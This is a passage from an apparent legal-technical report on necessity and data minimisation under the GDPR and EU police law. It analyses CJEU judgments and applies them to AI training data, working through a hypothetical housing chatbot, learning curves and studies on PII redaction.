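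Between these two judgments, the Court dealt with data storage. *ECJ Ruling on Right to Erasure of Biometric and Genetic Data* (Pingen, 2024) describes the case of a Bulgarian convicted of perjury who could not get his data erased from police records, even after legal rehabilitation had cleared the conviction from his criminal record. Under Bulgarian law, police kept the data of everyone convicted of an intentional offence until they died.

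In that case, C-118/22, the CJEU accepted that old records can be useful because they can link a convicted person to another crime or clear them of one. For serious crimes, keeping biometric and genetic data until death may even be strictly necessary. But convicted people do not all present the same risk, so a single retention period for everyone is too broad. Rehabilitation may indicate a lower risk, but it does not automatically make the data unnecessary. The Court ruled out storage until death unless the police periodically review whether it is still needed and people can have their data erased when it is not.

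In the later Czech case C-57/23, the police had taken fingerprints, photographs and DNA from a deputy minister whom a court went on to convict of misconduct over a subsidy. In 2025 the CJEU accepted a law that allows "indiscriminate" collection from everyone suspected of an intentional offence. According to MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*, the outcome differed from the Bulgarian case because Czech police "may" collect the data, whereas Bulgarian police had to. Czech police must therefore still decide in each case, using criteria developed by the national courts. The law did not need a maximum storage period either, since it provided for a review every three years. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-57/23 / Judgment* (2025), each review must test whether longer storage is strictly necessary.

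A police force that may collect data from everyone can easily do so out of habit, so the difference between "may" and "must" could be small in practice. The next judgment made habitual collection harder. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* describes a climate activist in Paris who refused to let the police photograph and fingerprint him after an unauthorised demonstration. French courts acquitted him of the offences connected with the demonstration but fined him €300 for refusing. Under the ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces, the police must assess whether collection is strictly necessary for each suspect and state their reasons each time. A state may still punish a refusal, provided the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

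### How ordinary data become sensitive

Outside the police directive, the kind of data matters just as much, and it is less obvious than the list in Article 9 of the GDPR suggests. Under recital 51, for example, photographs count as biometric data only when processed with technical means that allow the unique identification or authentication of a person. A folder of portraits is therefore not biometric data, but face measurements computed from the portraits to recognise people are.

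Sensitive information that can be inferred from other data is harder to control. In case C-184/20, the head of an organisation that received public money in Lithuania had failed to file a declaration of private interests. Lithuania's Chief Ethics Commission published such declarations online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. A reader could infer the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, although the form did not ask about it.

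In 2022 the CJEU ruled that data likely to reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly are sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which could suggest that the second group covers only direct statements. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court rejected this reading because it would have created a distinction between types of sensitive data and did not fit the GDPR as a whole.

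A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU considered Meta's collection of data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which touched on sensitive subjects. The Court held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. It does not matter whether the controller wanted the sensitive information or whether the information is correct.

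This could be the most far-reaching rule in the section for AI developers. A sizeable web scrape or a month of chatbot conversations will contain someone's remark about a diagnosis or a vote. Taken literally, the rule would place both datasets under Article 9, even if the developer has no interest in that information.

A developer can limit the consequences by filtering out sensitive items during collection, which puts the remaining data outside the rule's wording. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves may also cover some items, but not a post about a neighbour's illness. In 2025 a court in Cologne declined to apply the rule in full to Meta's AI training, so the rule's reach is still in dispute.

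It is less clear which test sensitive data must then pass. The exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR never say "strictly necessary". However, recital 51 describes them as derogations from a general prohibition, and in *South Lanarkshire* Lady Hale reserved the strict reading for derogations. A careful controller should therefore prepare for something close to the strict test.

### The grounds open to companies

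A company with ordinary personal data has to choose among the grounds in Article 6, and the contract ground is narrow. The EDPB (2026) says in a summary of its guidelines that improving a service or developing new features is generally not necessary for performing the current contract. Preventing fraud is rarely necessary for it either. So a chatbot provider that wants to keep a conversation to improve its model needs consent or a legitimate interest.

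The GDPR's recitals use stricter wording about legitimate interest for two common purposes. Recital 47 recognises a legitimate interest in processing "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, as far as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include preventing unauthorised access, stopping the distribution of malicious code and ending denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails.

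An AI provider's login records fit recital 49 well, since the provider needs them to detect stolen accounts. Conversations in which users plan violence do not fit it, because they do not threaten the security of a network. Requests for help with malware fall between the two, because the likely target is usually somebody else's computer. Monitoring that falls outside the recital can still be lawful, but the provider then has to show for itself that its interest is legitimate.

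Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone on their own, and Article 6(1)(f) only requires the processing to be "necessary". It would also be odd if preventing fraud, which the lawmakers singled out for approval, faced a harder test than direct marketing, which recital 47 mentions without the word "strictly". On the better reading, the two recitals mean that a company need not argue that its interest is legitimate as long as it keeps the data to the minimum, though it must still pass the balancing step.

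### When a law commands the collection

The Lithuanian ethics commission could say that the law required it to publish the declarations. The CJEU agreed that publication was therefore necessary for complying with a legal obligation, one of the grounds in Article 6. But Article 6(3) requires the law behind such an obligation to serve a public interest and be proportionate, so the Court also examined the law.

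Fighting corruption was a legitimate aim, and publishing the declarations could help, but the commission could check them without putting them on the internet. It said it did not have enough staff to check them all, and the Court answered that a lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights. The Court also saw no evidence that the legislature had examined whether it could limit the number of people with access.

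When a law requires a company to keep records, most of the necessity question therefore moves from the controller to the legislator. The company still has to show that it collects no more than the law requires, and a court can refuse to apply a law that requires too much. Where a law only permits the use of data, as Article 4a of the AI Act does for sensitive data used to find and correct bias, the company has to show that it needs to use the data.

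### What "strictly necessary" adds to an ordinary ground

The Lithuanian judgment also helps explain why the CJEU confusingly writes "strictly necessary" under ordinary grounds. The Court defined necessity in the ordinary way because limits on data protection "must apply only in so far as is strictly necessary". The phrase therefore explained the ordinary test and did not add another one.

In its 2023 Bulgarian judgment, the Court relied on the same definition, citing the Lithuanian case. Its test was stricter because it also required steps such as considering non-sensitive data and weighing the importance of the purpose. When reading other judgments, an assessor can check for these added requirements to tell whether the Court is applying the strict test or ordinary necessity.

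The same goes for legitimate interest, where the Court used the phrase in the case of the Riga taxi passenger and again in *Meta*. There it mainly affects the amount of data, because the words "in so far as" concern extent. The Court also reads necessity together with data minimisation, so a controller has to justify each item and not just the dataset as a whole. In the Lithuanian case, only data whose publication would help prevent conflicts of interest could go online. Similarly, a chatbot provider's good reason for logging an account identifier and the time of a flagged message does not justify logging the user's full history.

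### Six AI datasets

The table applies the five questions to data that AI developers and police forces commonly collect. The controller always bears the initial burden of proof, but the amount of detail it must provide varies.

| Dataset | Test | Legal source | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web scrape for training a general model | Ordinary necessity, plus an exception for sensitive data | Articles 6(1)(f) and 9(2) GDPR | The developer must justify the sources and kinds of data it collects |
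| User chats kept for training | Ordinary necessity, or consent; plus an exception for sensitive data | Articles 6(1)(f) or 6(1)(a), and 9(2) GDPR | The provider must show that it needs the chats, or that users validly consented |
| Ethnicity labels for bias testing | Strict necessity | Article 4a of the AI Act, alongside the GDPR | The company that runs the test must show that other data would not do |
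| Safety logs | Ordinary necessity, with the "strictly necessary" limit for fraud and network security; plus an exception for sensitive data | Article 6(1)(f) GDPR with recitals 47 and 49; Article 9(2) GDPR | The provider must justify each kind of record and how long it keeps it |
| Identity checks on users | Ordinary necessity for reading a document; an exception as well for matching a face | Article 6(1) GDPR; Article 9(2) GDPR for the face match | The company must show that a simpler check would not work, and that any consent was explicit and free |
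| Police face images used for identification | Strict necessity | Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive and national law | The police must give reasons for each person |

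## Fixing the purpose and comparing less intrusive alternatives

Once an assessor knows which test applies, they have to define the purpose before comparing alternatives, because an alternative can only be judged against what it is supposed to achieve. In 2017 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, published a necessity toolkit for people who draft EU laws. Its four steps are to describe the measure in detail, identify the rights it limits, define its objective, and choose the effective option that intrudes least.

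A company that relies on legitimate interest starts from a shorter list. In the CJEU's *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), the case of the trolleybus and the taxi door, the judges set three conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the data must be needed for it, and the rights of the person concerned must not take precedence. The last condition is the balancing step, which comes later. The need for the data is where most of the work lies, and with the toolkit's order in mind it breaks down into four tasks:

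1. State the purpose.
2. Show that the data serve it.
3. List the other ways of achieving it.
4. Ask whether any of them would reasonably work as well with less intrusion.

The last task paraphrases the Court's formula. FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces the requirement that the controller's interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less. If such means exist, the assessment ends and the controller has to use them or give up the plan.

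The trolleybus company's request illustrates all four. The company had first claimed on the taxi's insurance, but the insurer refused because the passenger, not the driver, had caused the damage. The purpose was therefore to sue the passenger, and an address or identity number plainly served it. Latvia's data protection agency pointed to two other routes, a request to the civil registry and an application to a court for the police file. The Latvian supreme court doubted that either would work, because several people might share the passenger's name and a claimant apparently had to know the defendant's address before suing. The CJEU relied on the Latvian court's account and found the extra details necessary, so an alternative counts for little if it may not achieve the purpose.

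### Useful is not enough: Meta

Larger companies usually have several purposes for the same data, and *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* shows that the necessity test can give a different result for each. In 2019, Germany's competition authority objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. A German court asked the CJEU whether the linking was necessary for Meta's contract with its users or for its legitimate interests.

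For processing based on a contract, the Court required it to be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the company owes the user. It makes no difference that the processing is useful or mentioned in the terms of service. There must also be no "workable, less intrusive alternatives". Meta gave two justifications, personalised content and the seamless use of all its services. The judges agreed that users benefit from seeing posts that match their interests, but thought Meta could offer an equivalent network without personalisation. Facebook also does not need the data from Meta's other services, because people can open a Facebook account without subscribing to them and each service has its own user agreement.

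When a contract bundles services that can run independently, a court should assess each one separately. An AI company that sells a chatbot with an email program and a calendar therefore cannot justify the chatbot's data collection by showing that the calendar requires the data.

The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest of Meta's, but the German court had to check whether keeping Facebook secure really required data from outside Facebook. The Court did not accept passing information to the police as a legitimate interest, because a private company's interest must relate to its own economic activity, though a legal duty could justify it instead. This ruling is compatible with recital 50 of the GDPR, which covers reports in individual cases, if the Court was objecting to collecting everybody's data in order to have something to share. The Court declined to rule on "research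 and innovation for social good" because the German court's request did not explain how this purpose could justify the collection.

Of the purposes Meta listed, AI companies are most likely to rely on "product improvement". The CJEU accepted that it could be a legitimate interest and that the processing "may be necessary" for it. At the balancing step, the judges doubted only whether it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the collection, its impact, and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The broadest purpose on Meta's list therefore passed the necessity step with no discussion of alternatives.

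### Asking first: the tennis federation

Anyone who joins a tennis club affiliated with the Dutch tennis federation, the KNLTB, automatically becomes a member of the federation. In 2018 the federation sold members' data to two sponsors. A sports shop received names and addresses for a leaflet with special offers. The country's largest gambling provider also received dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses and the names of members' clubs, for a telephone campaign. Some members complained, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the federation €525,000.

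In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the CJEU held that a legitimate interest must be lawful but doesn't have to be set out in a statute. It rejected the Dutch data protection authority's argument that only interests recognised in law could be legitimate. Under the court's reading, even selling data to advertisers could qualify.

The federation had difficulty with the necessity test. The Court pointed out that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. This might have been the least intrusive way to serve the federation's interest "in an equally efficient manner", but the Dutch court had to check that.

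Whether asking members would be equally efficient depends on the federation's purpose, since many would presumably say no to calls from a casino company. The federation told the Dutch court that it wanted a stronger link with its members and discounts that would make tennis more affordable. If that was the purpose, it loses almost nothing by asking, because members who refuse did not want the discounts. If the purpose was to earn money from the whole membership list, each refusal is a loss. The CJEU described the interest as a commercial one, in disclosing data for payment, and still suggested asking, so it seems not to have thought that losing unwilling members made the alternative inadequate.

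This reasoning is strong where a controller is already in touch with people and wants their data for something outside that relationship. A chatbot provider can ask its users on screen as easily as a tennis federation can email its members. But the Court cannot have meant the reasoning to apply generally. Any controller that can contact people can ask for their consent, so little would be left of legitimate interest as a ground, yet Article 6 lists the two grounds separately. The Court also wrote only that asking "may" work.

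### Monsieur or Madame: the French railway

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), the CNIL reasoned that the data was necessary for the transport contract and that addressing customers by title was general practice in France.

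The CJEU agreed with part of this. *CJEU finds customers' title is not necessary data* (Van Quathem and Bertrand, 2025) reports that a controller may rely on aims other than the main subject of the contract if they form an integral part of it. Writing to customers met this test, since a railway has to send the ticket, announce changes to the journey and handle complaints, but it can do this without knowing anyone's gender. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) describes a general greeting that suits everyone as "a workable and less intrusive solution".

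SNCF also mentioned night trains, which have same-gender carriages, and help for passengers with disabilities. Neither could justify asking everyone, including those who travel by day and need no assistance. Many AI companies make the same mistake when they store all conversations because a few will be useful. If the need arises only for some people, the controller should ask why it cannot collect the data from them alone.

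Legitimate interest did not justify the tick box either. *Do you really need my title?* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, notes that the judges thought first and last names were enough to personalise messages, and that common practices and social conventions could not establish necessity. A company that defends training on user data "because the whole industry does" is making the same kind of argument as the CNIL.

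In FRA's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, the judges ruled that a possible right to object has no bearing on whether processing is necessary. AI companies often rely on that right in their arguments, but under this ruling an opt-out button cannot make up for a missing comparison of alternatives. The judgment does not ban collecting titles altogether, and the commentary suggests that a company could offer an optional field and rely on consent.

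### How the wording of the purpose settles the result

SNCF's purpose could be described in at least three ways. Getting passengers their tickets required an email address, and writing to them politely required a name at most. Addressing each customer by gender required the customer's title, because no other data could do that. The Court chose the second description, which practically decided the case. Most of the argument about alternatives was really about which of these was the purpose.

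Defining a purpose to include the method rules out every alternative. Meškić and Samardžić made this objection to the phone records cases. Defining the purpose as "showing personalised content" creates the same problem, which the CJEU avoided by asking what the social network owed its users.

The opposite mistake is to state an open-ended purpose such as "improve our services". This sets no level at which the service is good enough, so more data always serve it. It also rules out any less intrusive alternative that the controller could combine with the intrusive data. If a company could improve its model with public text alone, adding users' conversations might improve it a little more, so public text alone is never quite "just as effective". This may be why "product improvement" met resistance only at the balancing step.

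Critics of a controller can manipulate the wording of its purpose too. If the railway's purpose were just "to carry passengers", it could sell anonymous paper tickets at a counter and would need no customer data. This wording would rule out online sales, and the Court did not go nearly that far. A fair wording describes the service the controller actually offers.

Companies have to make this choice by the time they collect the data. The CJEU said that if SNCF had not told customers at that point which legitimate interest it was pursuing, that alone would prevent it from relying on legitimate interests. A provider whose privacy notice says "to improve our services" will find it hard to argue later that it had a more precise purpose in mind.

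### One purpose worded three ways

A hypothetical provider runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. Lawyers mark its answers to a fixed set of 1,000 questions in English and another in Lithuanian, and find 8% of the English answers and 20% of the Lithuanian answers wrong. The provider has stored 300,000 conversations with Lithuanian users and wants to train the model on them. In these conversations, users have told the chatbot about debts, illnesses and quarrels with neighbours.

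Its first draft of the purpose reads "to improve our services for our users". All 300,000 conversations pass the necessity test under that wording, and so would conversations in every other language, users' locations and their payment records, because each might help improve something.

The second draft reads "to train our assistant on real conversations with Lithuanian users". This is narrower, but it rules out all alternatives before anyone can compare them, since public legal texts and questions written by volunteers are not real conversations with Lithuanian users.

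A usable version would be "to reduce wrong answers to Lithuanian housing questions from 20% to about 8%, the level in English". It states a result, a way of measuring it and a stopping point, but leaves the method open, so the provider can test several methods on the same questions. The results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Training material | Wrong answers afterwards | Whose personal data | Extra cost |
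|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian housing laws, official guidance and published court decisions | 13% | Few people, mostly in court decisions | €5,000 |
| The same, plus 10,000 questions written by paid law students | 9% | The students | €60,000 |
| The same legal texts, plus conversations from users who agree | 9% | About 6,000 willing users | €10,000 |
| The same legal texts, plus all stored conversations | 8% | Every Lithuanian user, and people they mention | Almost nothing |

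The table also shows that the conversations serve the purpose. The model trained on legal texts alone answered 13% of questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the model that was also trained on the conversations. This difference of 50 questions in 1,000 is unlikely to be chance. Legal texts alone are therefore not good enough.

The other two alternatives, asking users and paying students, come much closer to the full archive. With 90 wrong answers instead of 80, the gap is so small that a different set of questions could easily reverse it. Unless a larger test confirms the difference, the provider has not shown that the archive works better, and the stated target is only "about 8%" in any case. The provider should use one of those two alternatives. Even if the archive had clearly performed better, the provider would still have to find an exception for the remarks about illness and work out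 how many of the conversations it needed.

### Alternatives that cost more or work slightly worse

The law does not specify how much less effective an alternative may be before the controller can reject it. Under the ordinary test, the words "just as effectively" favour the controller, who may reject a method that clearly falls short of the purpose, but "reasonably" suggests that trivial differences do not matter. The tennis judgment's terms, "equally appropriate" and "equally efficient", are no more exact.

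How effective an alternative must be depends on the legal ground and the test. For a contract, it only has to be "workable", and a version of Facebook without personalisation qualified even though users might like it less. Under strict necessity, the question in *Schecke* was whether a milder measure would "still contribute effectively". Suppose the paid students' questions had cut the error rate to only 11%, and a larger test confirmed the gap. Under ordinary necessity, the provider could probably go on to the balancing step with its archive. Under strict necessity it probably could not, because 11% is still a large improvement on 20%.

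Cost is harder to assess, and the cases differ. In the Lithuanian case about published declarations, the Court did not accept a staff shortage as an excuse for interfering with fundamental rights. In *Schecke*, it did accept an "unreasonable administrative burden" as a reason to publish the names of companies, where the intrusion was mild. Article 25 of the GDPR, on building data protection into the design of a system, requires controllers to take into account the "cost of implementation" along with the risks to people.

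The best way to reconcile these is to treat cost as part of whether an alternative is reasonable and to compare it with the intrusion the alternative would avoid. On that view, it matters little that the archive is free, since data a company already holds will nearly always be cheaper than data it has to buy. Spending €60,000 to spare every Lithuanian user would be reasonable for most companies that can afford to train models. It might not be for a tenants' charity, but the charity could still ask its users for €10,000. A price that made the whole project impossible would be a serious argument, provided the charity could document it.

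### Who has to prove that the alternatives fail

The controller bears the burden of proof, and the CJEU made clear in the Meta case that this includes proving that the processing is lawful. To rely on the contract ground, the controller must be able to show why the contract cannot work without the processing.

No one can prove that every conceivable alternative fails, though, so the duty must have a limit. The tennis and railway judgments suggest that a controller should at least have compared the obvious options and written down why it rejected them. In each case the Court named a specific alternative that any manager could have thought of, which was asking the members in the first and using a neutral greeting in the second. A complainant who says only that "there must be another way" gives a court little to examine. But one who names a concrete method should not also have to prove that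 it works, because only the provider has the model, test questions and logs needed to find out.

To prove that real conversations train a better model than invented ones, an AI provider has to train on real conversations, which is what it has to justify. A pilot with users who have agreed avoids this circularity. If the conversations of 6,000 volunteers add nothing to what the students' questions achieve, the provider probably does not need the other users' data, and it has learned this without using that data. If they help a great deal, the provider has evidence for its case, but training on volunteers' conversations is then also an alternative that already works.

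### Evidence that goes out of date

The alternatives in the Meta, tennis and railway cases do not change much over time. A neutral greeting, for example, was as available in 1990 as it is now. But AI training methods change within months, and a technique that produced useless artificial conversations one year may produce good ones the next. A test can therefore be correct when the provider runs it and misleading by the time a regulator reads it.

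The GDPR addresses this outside its article on legal grounds. Article 25 requires controllers to consider the "state of the art" both when they decide how to process data and "at the time of the processing itself". The duty to review impact assessments also helps, but neither rule sets a timetable. The three-year review that satisfied the CJEU for Czech police records would be much too slow for a company that retrains its model every few months.

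On a sensible reading, if the provider properly compared the available methods before a training run, a better method published afterwards should not make that run unlawful. Keeping the 300,000 conversations for the next run is a new decision, however, and needs a new comparison. The provider could repeat its test with the same questions before each run and record the date, the model and the method used to produce each alternative. Without such a record, it would be relying on an old result to show that today's alternatives fail, and because it bears the burden of proof, any doubt about that result counts against it.

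## Measuring how much data is enough

The provider of the housing chatbot compared different kinds of training material but never assessed how many conversations it would need if only conversations would work. The GDPR addresses this through the data minimisation principle, which the CJEU applied in 2024 to a company that had set no limit on its use of personal data.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta in a case about the use of data from outside Facebook for advertising, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024). The operative part of the judgment, in EUR-Lex's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), covers data from any source. A platform may not use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction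 as to type". The judges added that mentioning one's sexual orientation at a public panel discussion does not allow the platform to use other data about that orientation, gathered from partner websites and apps, for personalised advertising.

The ruling forbids the extreme case but sets no numerical limit for other cases. heise's *ECJ* points out that the GDPR has no fixed storage period either, and the final decision lay with the Austrian court. In machine learning, developers can measure how much additional data contribute, which gives an assessor a better basis than guessing.

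### Six things to limit

The judgment mentions time and type. The EDPB, which *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) quotes, adds the volume of data and their "level of detail". Access and retention also matter. For the housing chatbot, the choices might look like this:

| What to limit | Loose setting | Tighter setting |
|---|---|---|
| People | Every Lithuanian user | 5,000 users chosen at random |
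| Fields | The conversation and the whole account record | The conversation alone |
| Period | Everything since the launch | The last 12 months |
| Precision | The exact address | The municipality |
| Access | All engineers | The training team |
| Retention | Indefinite | Until the training run and its checks are over |

The period is how far back the data go, and retention is how long the controller keeps them afterwards. If a model uses only the last 12 months of data, the company's retention policy should require it to delete anything older, according to *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

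The controller needs to test only some of these limits by experiment. Using data that cover fewer people, fields or months can make a model worse, so the controller has to measure the loss. Restricting access to the data usually doesn't reduce accuracy, and neither does deleting the data after training, unless the controller needs them to retrain the model or find faults in it.

### The learning curve

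A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. Developers draw one by training the same model on, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the data and testing each version on the same questions. An invented but typical curve is

error = 0.05 + 2n^(-0.3)

where n is the number of records. The 0.05 is a floor of 5% that more data of this kind cannot lower, perhaps because some of the questions have no clear answer. The other term shrinks as n grows, and it halves with every tenfold increase, because 10^(-0.3) is about 0.5.

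| Records | Error | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.32% | |
| 1 million | 8.17% | 3.2 percentage points |
| 10 million | 6.59% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 100 million | 5.80% | 0.8 percentage points |

Each step yields half the gain of the one before and needs ten times as many additional records: 900,000, then 9 million, then 90 million.

Real curves are less smooth. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) describes three phases that earlier researchers had found in machine translation. The model is poor with very little data, then its error falls steadily along a curve like the one above, and finally the error hardly falls. The paper also found these phases in people's ratings of films and local businesses, and argued that a company in the last phase would struggle to call further collection "necessary".

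### Where to stop

The formula never reaches that last phase, because every extra record lowers the error a little. That makes "the lowest possible error" as open-ended a purpose as "improve our services".

If the target is an error of 7%, the developer needs about 4.6 million records. For 6% it needs about 47 million, and no amount of data will reach 5%. Writing 6% instead of 7% into the stated purpose would therefore mean the developer may collect about ten times as much data. The developer could instead stop when the next million records would cut the error by less than 0.1 percentage points, which happens at a little over 5 million records. With a threshold of 0.01 points, it would stop at about 33 million.

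These numbers have to come from the purpose, not the curve, and a regulator or court can ask whether the service needs that level of accuracy. Under the ICO's guidance, a developer that can achieve "sufficient" accuracy with fewer people or fewer details about each should do so. How much accuracy is sufficient depends on how a mistake affects people. A program that checks medicine doses can justify a lower target error rate, and so more data, than one that recommends films.

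Measuring small gains also requires a large test, as the housing chatbot's results showed. On 1,000 questions, the measured error of a model with a true error of 6.6% will typically be off by about 0.8 percentage points by chance, which is as large as the improvement from the last 90 million records. A developer who wants to rely on that improvement needs a test with many thousands of questions.

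### Experiments with ratings and bank records

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested how little data about a person a recommendation system needs. It used ratings from about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, who had each rated at least 45 films. The system had the full ratings of 70% of these users. For each of the others, it received at most 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings and had to predict some that the researchers had held back. A limit of 15 withheld 79% of the available ratings on average, and a limit of one withheld 99%.

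Researchers tested two standard algorithms for recommending films. The first matches each user with people of similar taste. On a scale from half a star to five, its typical error was 0.915 stars with all of a user's ratings, 0.963 with 15 chosen at random and 1.062 with one. The second summarises tastes in a few dozen numbers, and its error rose less, from 0.818 with all the ratings to 0.828 with 15 and 0.876 with one. It ranked films about as well from one rating as from all of them.

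These losses look smaller than they are because 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The system also had complete data on most users. The experiment shows that a service with full profiles of many people can serve others with less data on them. This is useful to a regulator, but it does not establish how many full profiles the service needs.

Shanmugam and colleagues addressed that question more directly by simulating a company that collects data in batches. After each batch, their method retrains the model on samples of different sizes, fits a curve with three pieces, one for each phase, and estimates how much the next rating would reduce the error. Collection stops once this estimate drops below a threshold.

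One method for deciding when to stop collecting data was tested on 1,500 people's Google ratings of local businesses, added in batches of 2%. It stopped after 41% of the data, close to the correct point of 42%, which was known from the full dataset. Three common methods that fit a single curve to all the results stopped at 53%, 62% and 73%. Such methods extend the steep part of the curve into the flat part, so they overestimate how much more data will help. A company that followed its own forecast in good faith could therefore collect far more data than it needed.

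The correct point itself depended on the batch size. It was 35% of the data with batches of 0.5% and 47% with batches of 7%, although the threshold was the same. Shanmugam and colleagues also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. An authority that receives such a calculation should ask about the batch size and the choice of model as well as the result.

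In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed individual entries from a table, so the model might learn from one customer's age and another's occupation. In the records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telephone campaign, they could keep 18.75% of the entries if they accepted a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% if they accepted a 5% drop.

They also ran one of their algorithms five times with different random settings, removing 75% of the entries each time. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26%. So there is no single "minimum dataset", and a complainant who shows that a smaller set would be enough need not show that it is the only one. But the algorithm needed the whole table to work out which entries were superfluous, so the result helps a controller decide what to delete but is less useful to one who has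 not yet collected any data. Collecting in batches is the better method in that case.

### Losses that the average hides

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in Lithuanian, and a smaller training set doubles their error rate from 10% to 20% while everyone else's stays the same. The overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point, which many developers would accept.

Biega and colleagues distinguished two versions of the data minimisation principle. The first requires that the average user lose only a little recommendation quality, and the second requires this for every user. In their experiment, the first was fairly easy to satisfy. The second was much harder, because every method they tried made some people's recommendations a good deal worse. They could not predict well who these people would be. For the algorithm that matches similar users, characteristics such as the number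 of ratings or the popularity of the films explained at most about a tenth of the variation between users.

Measuring each person separately does not solve this. Shanmugam and colleagues found that about 20% of users got worse predictions as the system collected more data. Part of this effect is noise, since they could test each person on only a few ratings. Groups are a more practical unit if the smallest one has enough records for a meaningful comparison.

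A developer can also distribute the burden of data collection unfairly. Some methods need less data overall because they collect the ratings that would improve the model most. Shanmugam and colleagues found that these methods took a large share of the data from a small number of people, and recommend collecting at random instead.

Article 5 of the GDPR partly addresses these problems by requiring data to be "adequate" as well as limited. Biega and colleagues point out that this can mean collecting more data about people whom a dataset underrepresents. The housing chatbot might have to use fewer English conversations and more Lithuanian ones.

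### Smaller datasets are not always safer

Data minimisation is supposed to protect people, but a learning curve measures only accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues tested the protection separately by having an attacker who already held the original data try to match each record to its reduced version. They scored the risk from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attacker always picks the right record first.

On a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the risk of re-identification stayed close to 1 for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. Each image contains so many values that a fifth of them is enough to tell it from the others. The problem was milder in the bank records. The images don't describe people, and few attackers hold a full copy of the original data, so the figure is close to a worst case. The ranking of the methods is still informative. Dropping whole records at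 random reduced the risk in step with the size of the dataset, because a removed record can't be matched to anyone. Dropping whole fields did little, because the remaining fields could still single people out.

They also tried a simple remedy, removing the most distinctive fields first, as one would with phone numbers. On the digits, this cut the risk by more than half with the same loss of accuracy.

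*Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies this idea to software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. It plots detection performance against the leakage of private information for many degrees of data reduction, and discards any setting that another one beats on both counts. The remaining settings form a frontier, which is probably the most useful picture an engineer can give a lawyer. If a company's system lies off the frontier, the company could protect people better without losing accuracy, so its processing is hard to call necessary. If the system lies on the frontier, someone still has to decide how to trade accuracy against privacy.

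### Taking personal details out of text

Developers of language models cannot remove personal details by dropping a column, because the details are scattered through running text and software has to find them first. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, searched a collection of web text in more than 1,800 languages and replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It left mathematical texts and program code alone because the search patterns kept flagging harmless strings there. The method does not catch names or remarks about illness, because they do not follow such patterns.

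They also removed pages from websites whose owners had since told AI crawlers to keep out, even if the pages had been crawled years before the objection. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest, but these figures don't measure any loss of quality. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports keeping both practices for the second generation of the model.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how masking personal details in training data affects a model's quality. They inserted invented personal details into medical and legal conversations, then trained one model on those conversations and another on a version in which Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, had replaced the details with labels such as PERSON. General quality fell only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how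 badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data.

The damage appeared in tasks that call for personal details, such as editing a letter that contains the user's name. The model trained on labels had learned to write them, and only 64.3% of its medical answers and 84.8% of its legal answers were free of labels, compared with 100% for the other model. Presidio also missed nearly half of the places mentioned and mistook some medicine doses for dates of birth.

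Presidio did much better in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), where it caught every personal detail in a sample task that turns CVs into profiles. Search patterns alone caught 88.9% and missed every name not known in advance. CVs probably make detection easier, since they give names and addresses in predictable places. A developer therefore cannot rely on a success rate measured on someone else's documents and has to check a sample of its own. Delay is a poor reason to skip redaction, at least for text being sent to a model, because the fastest method that caught everything took about 13 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the time the language model needed to answer.

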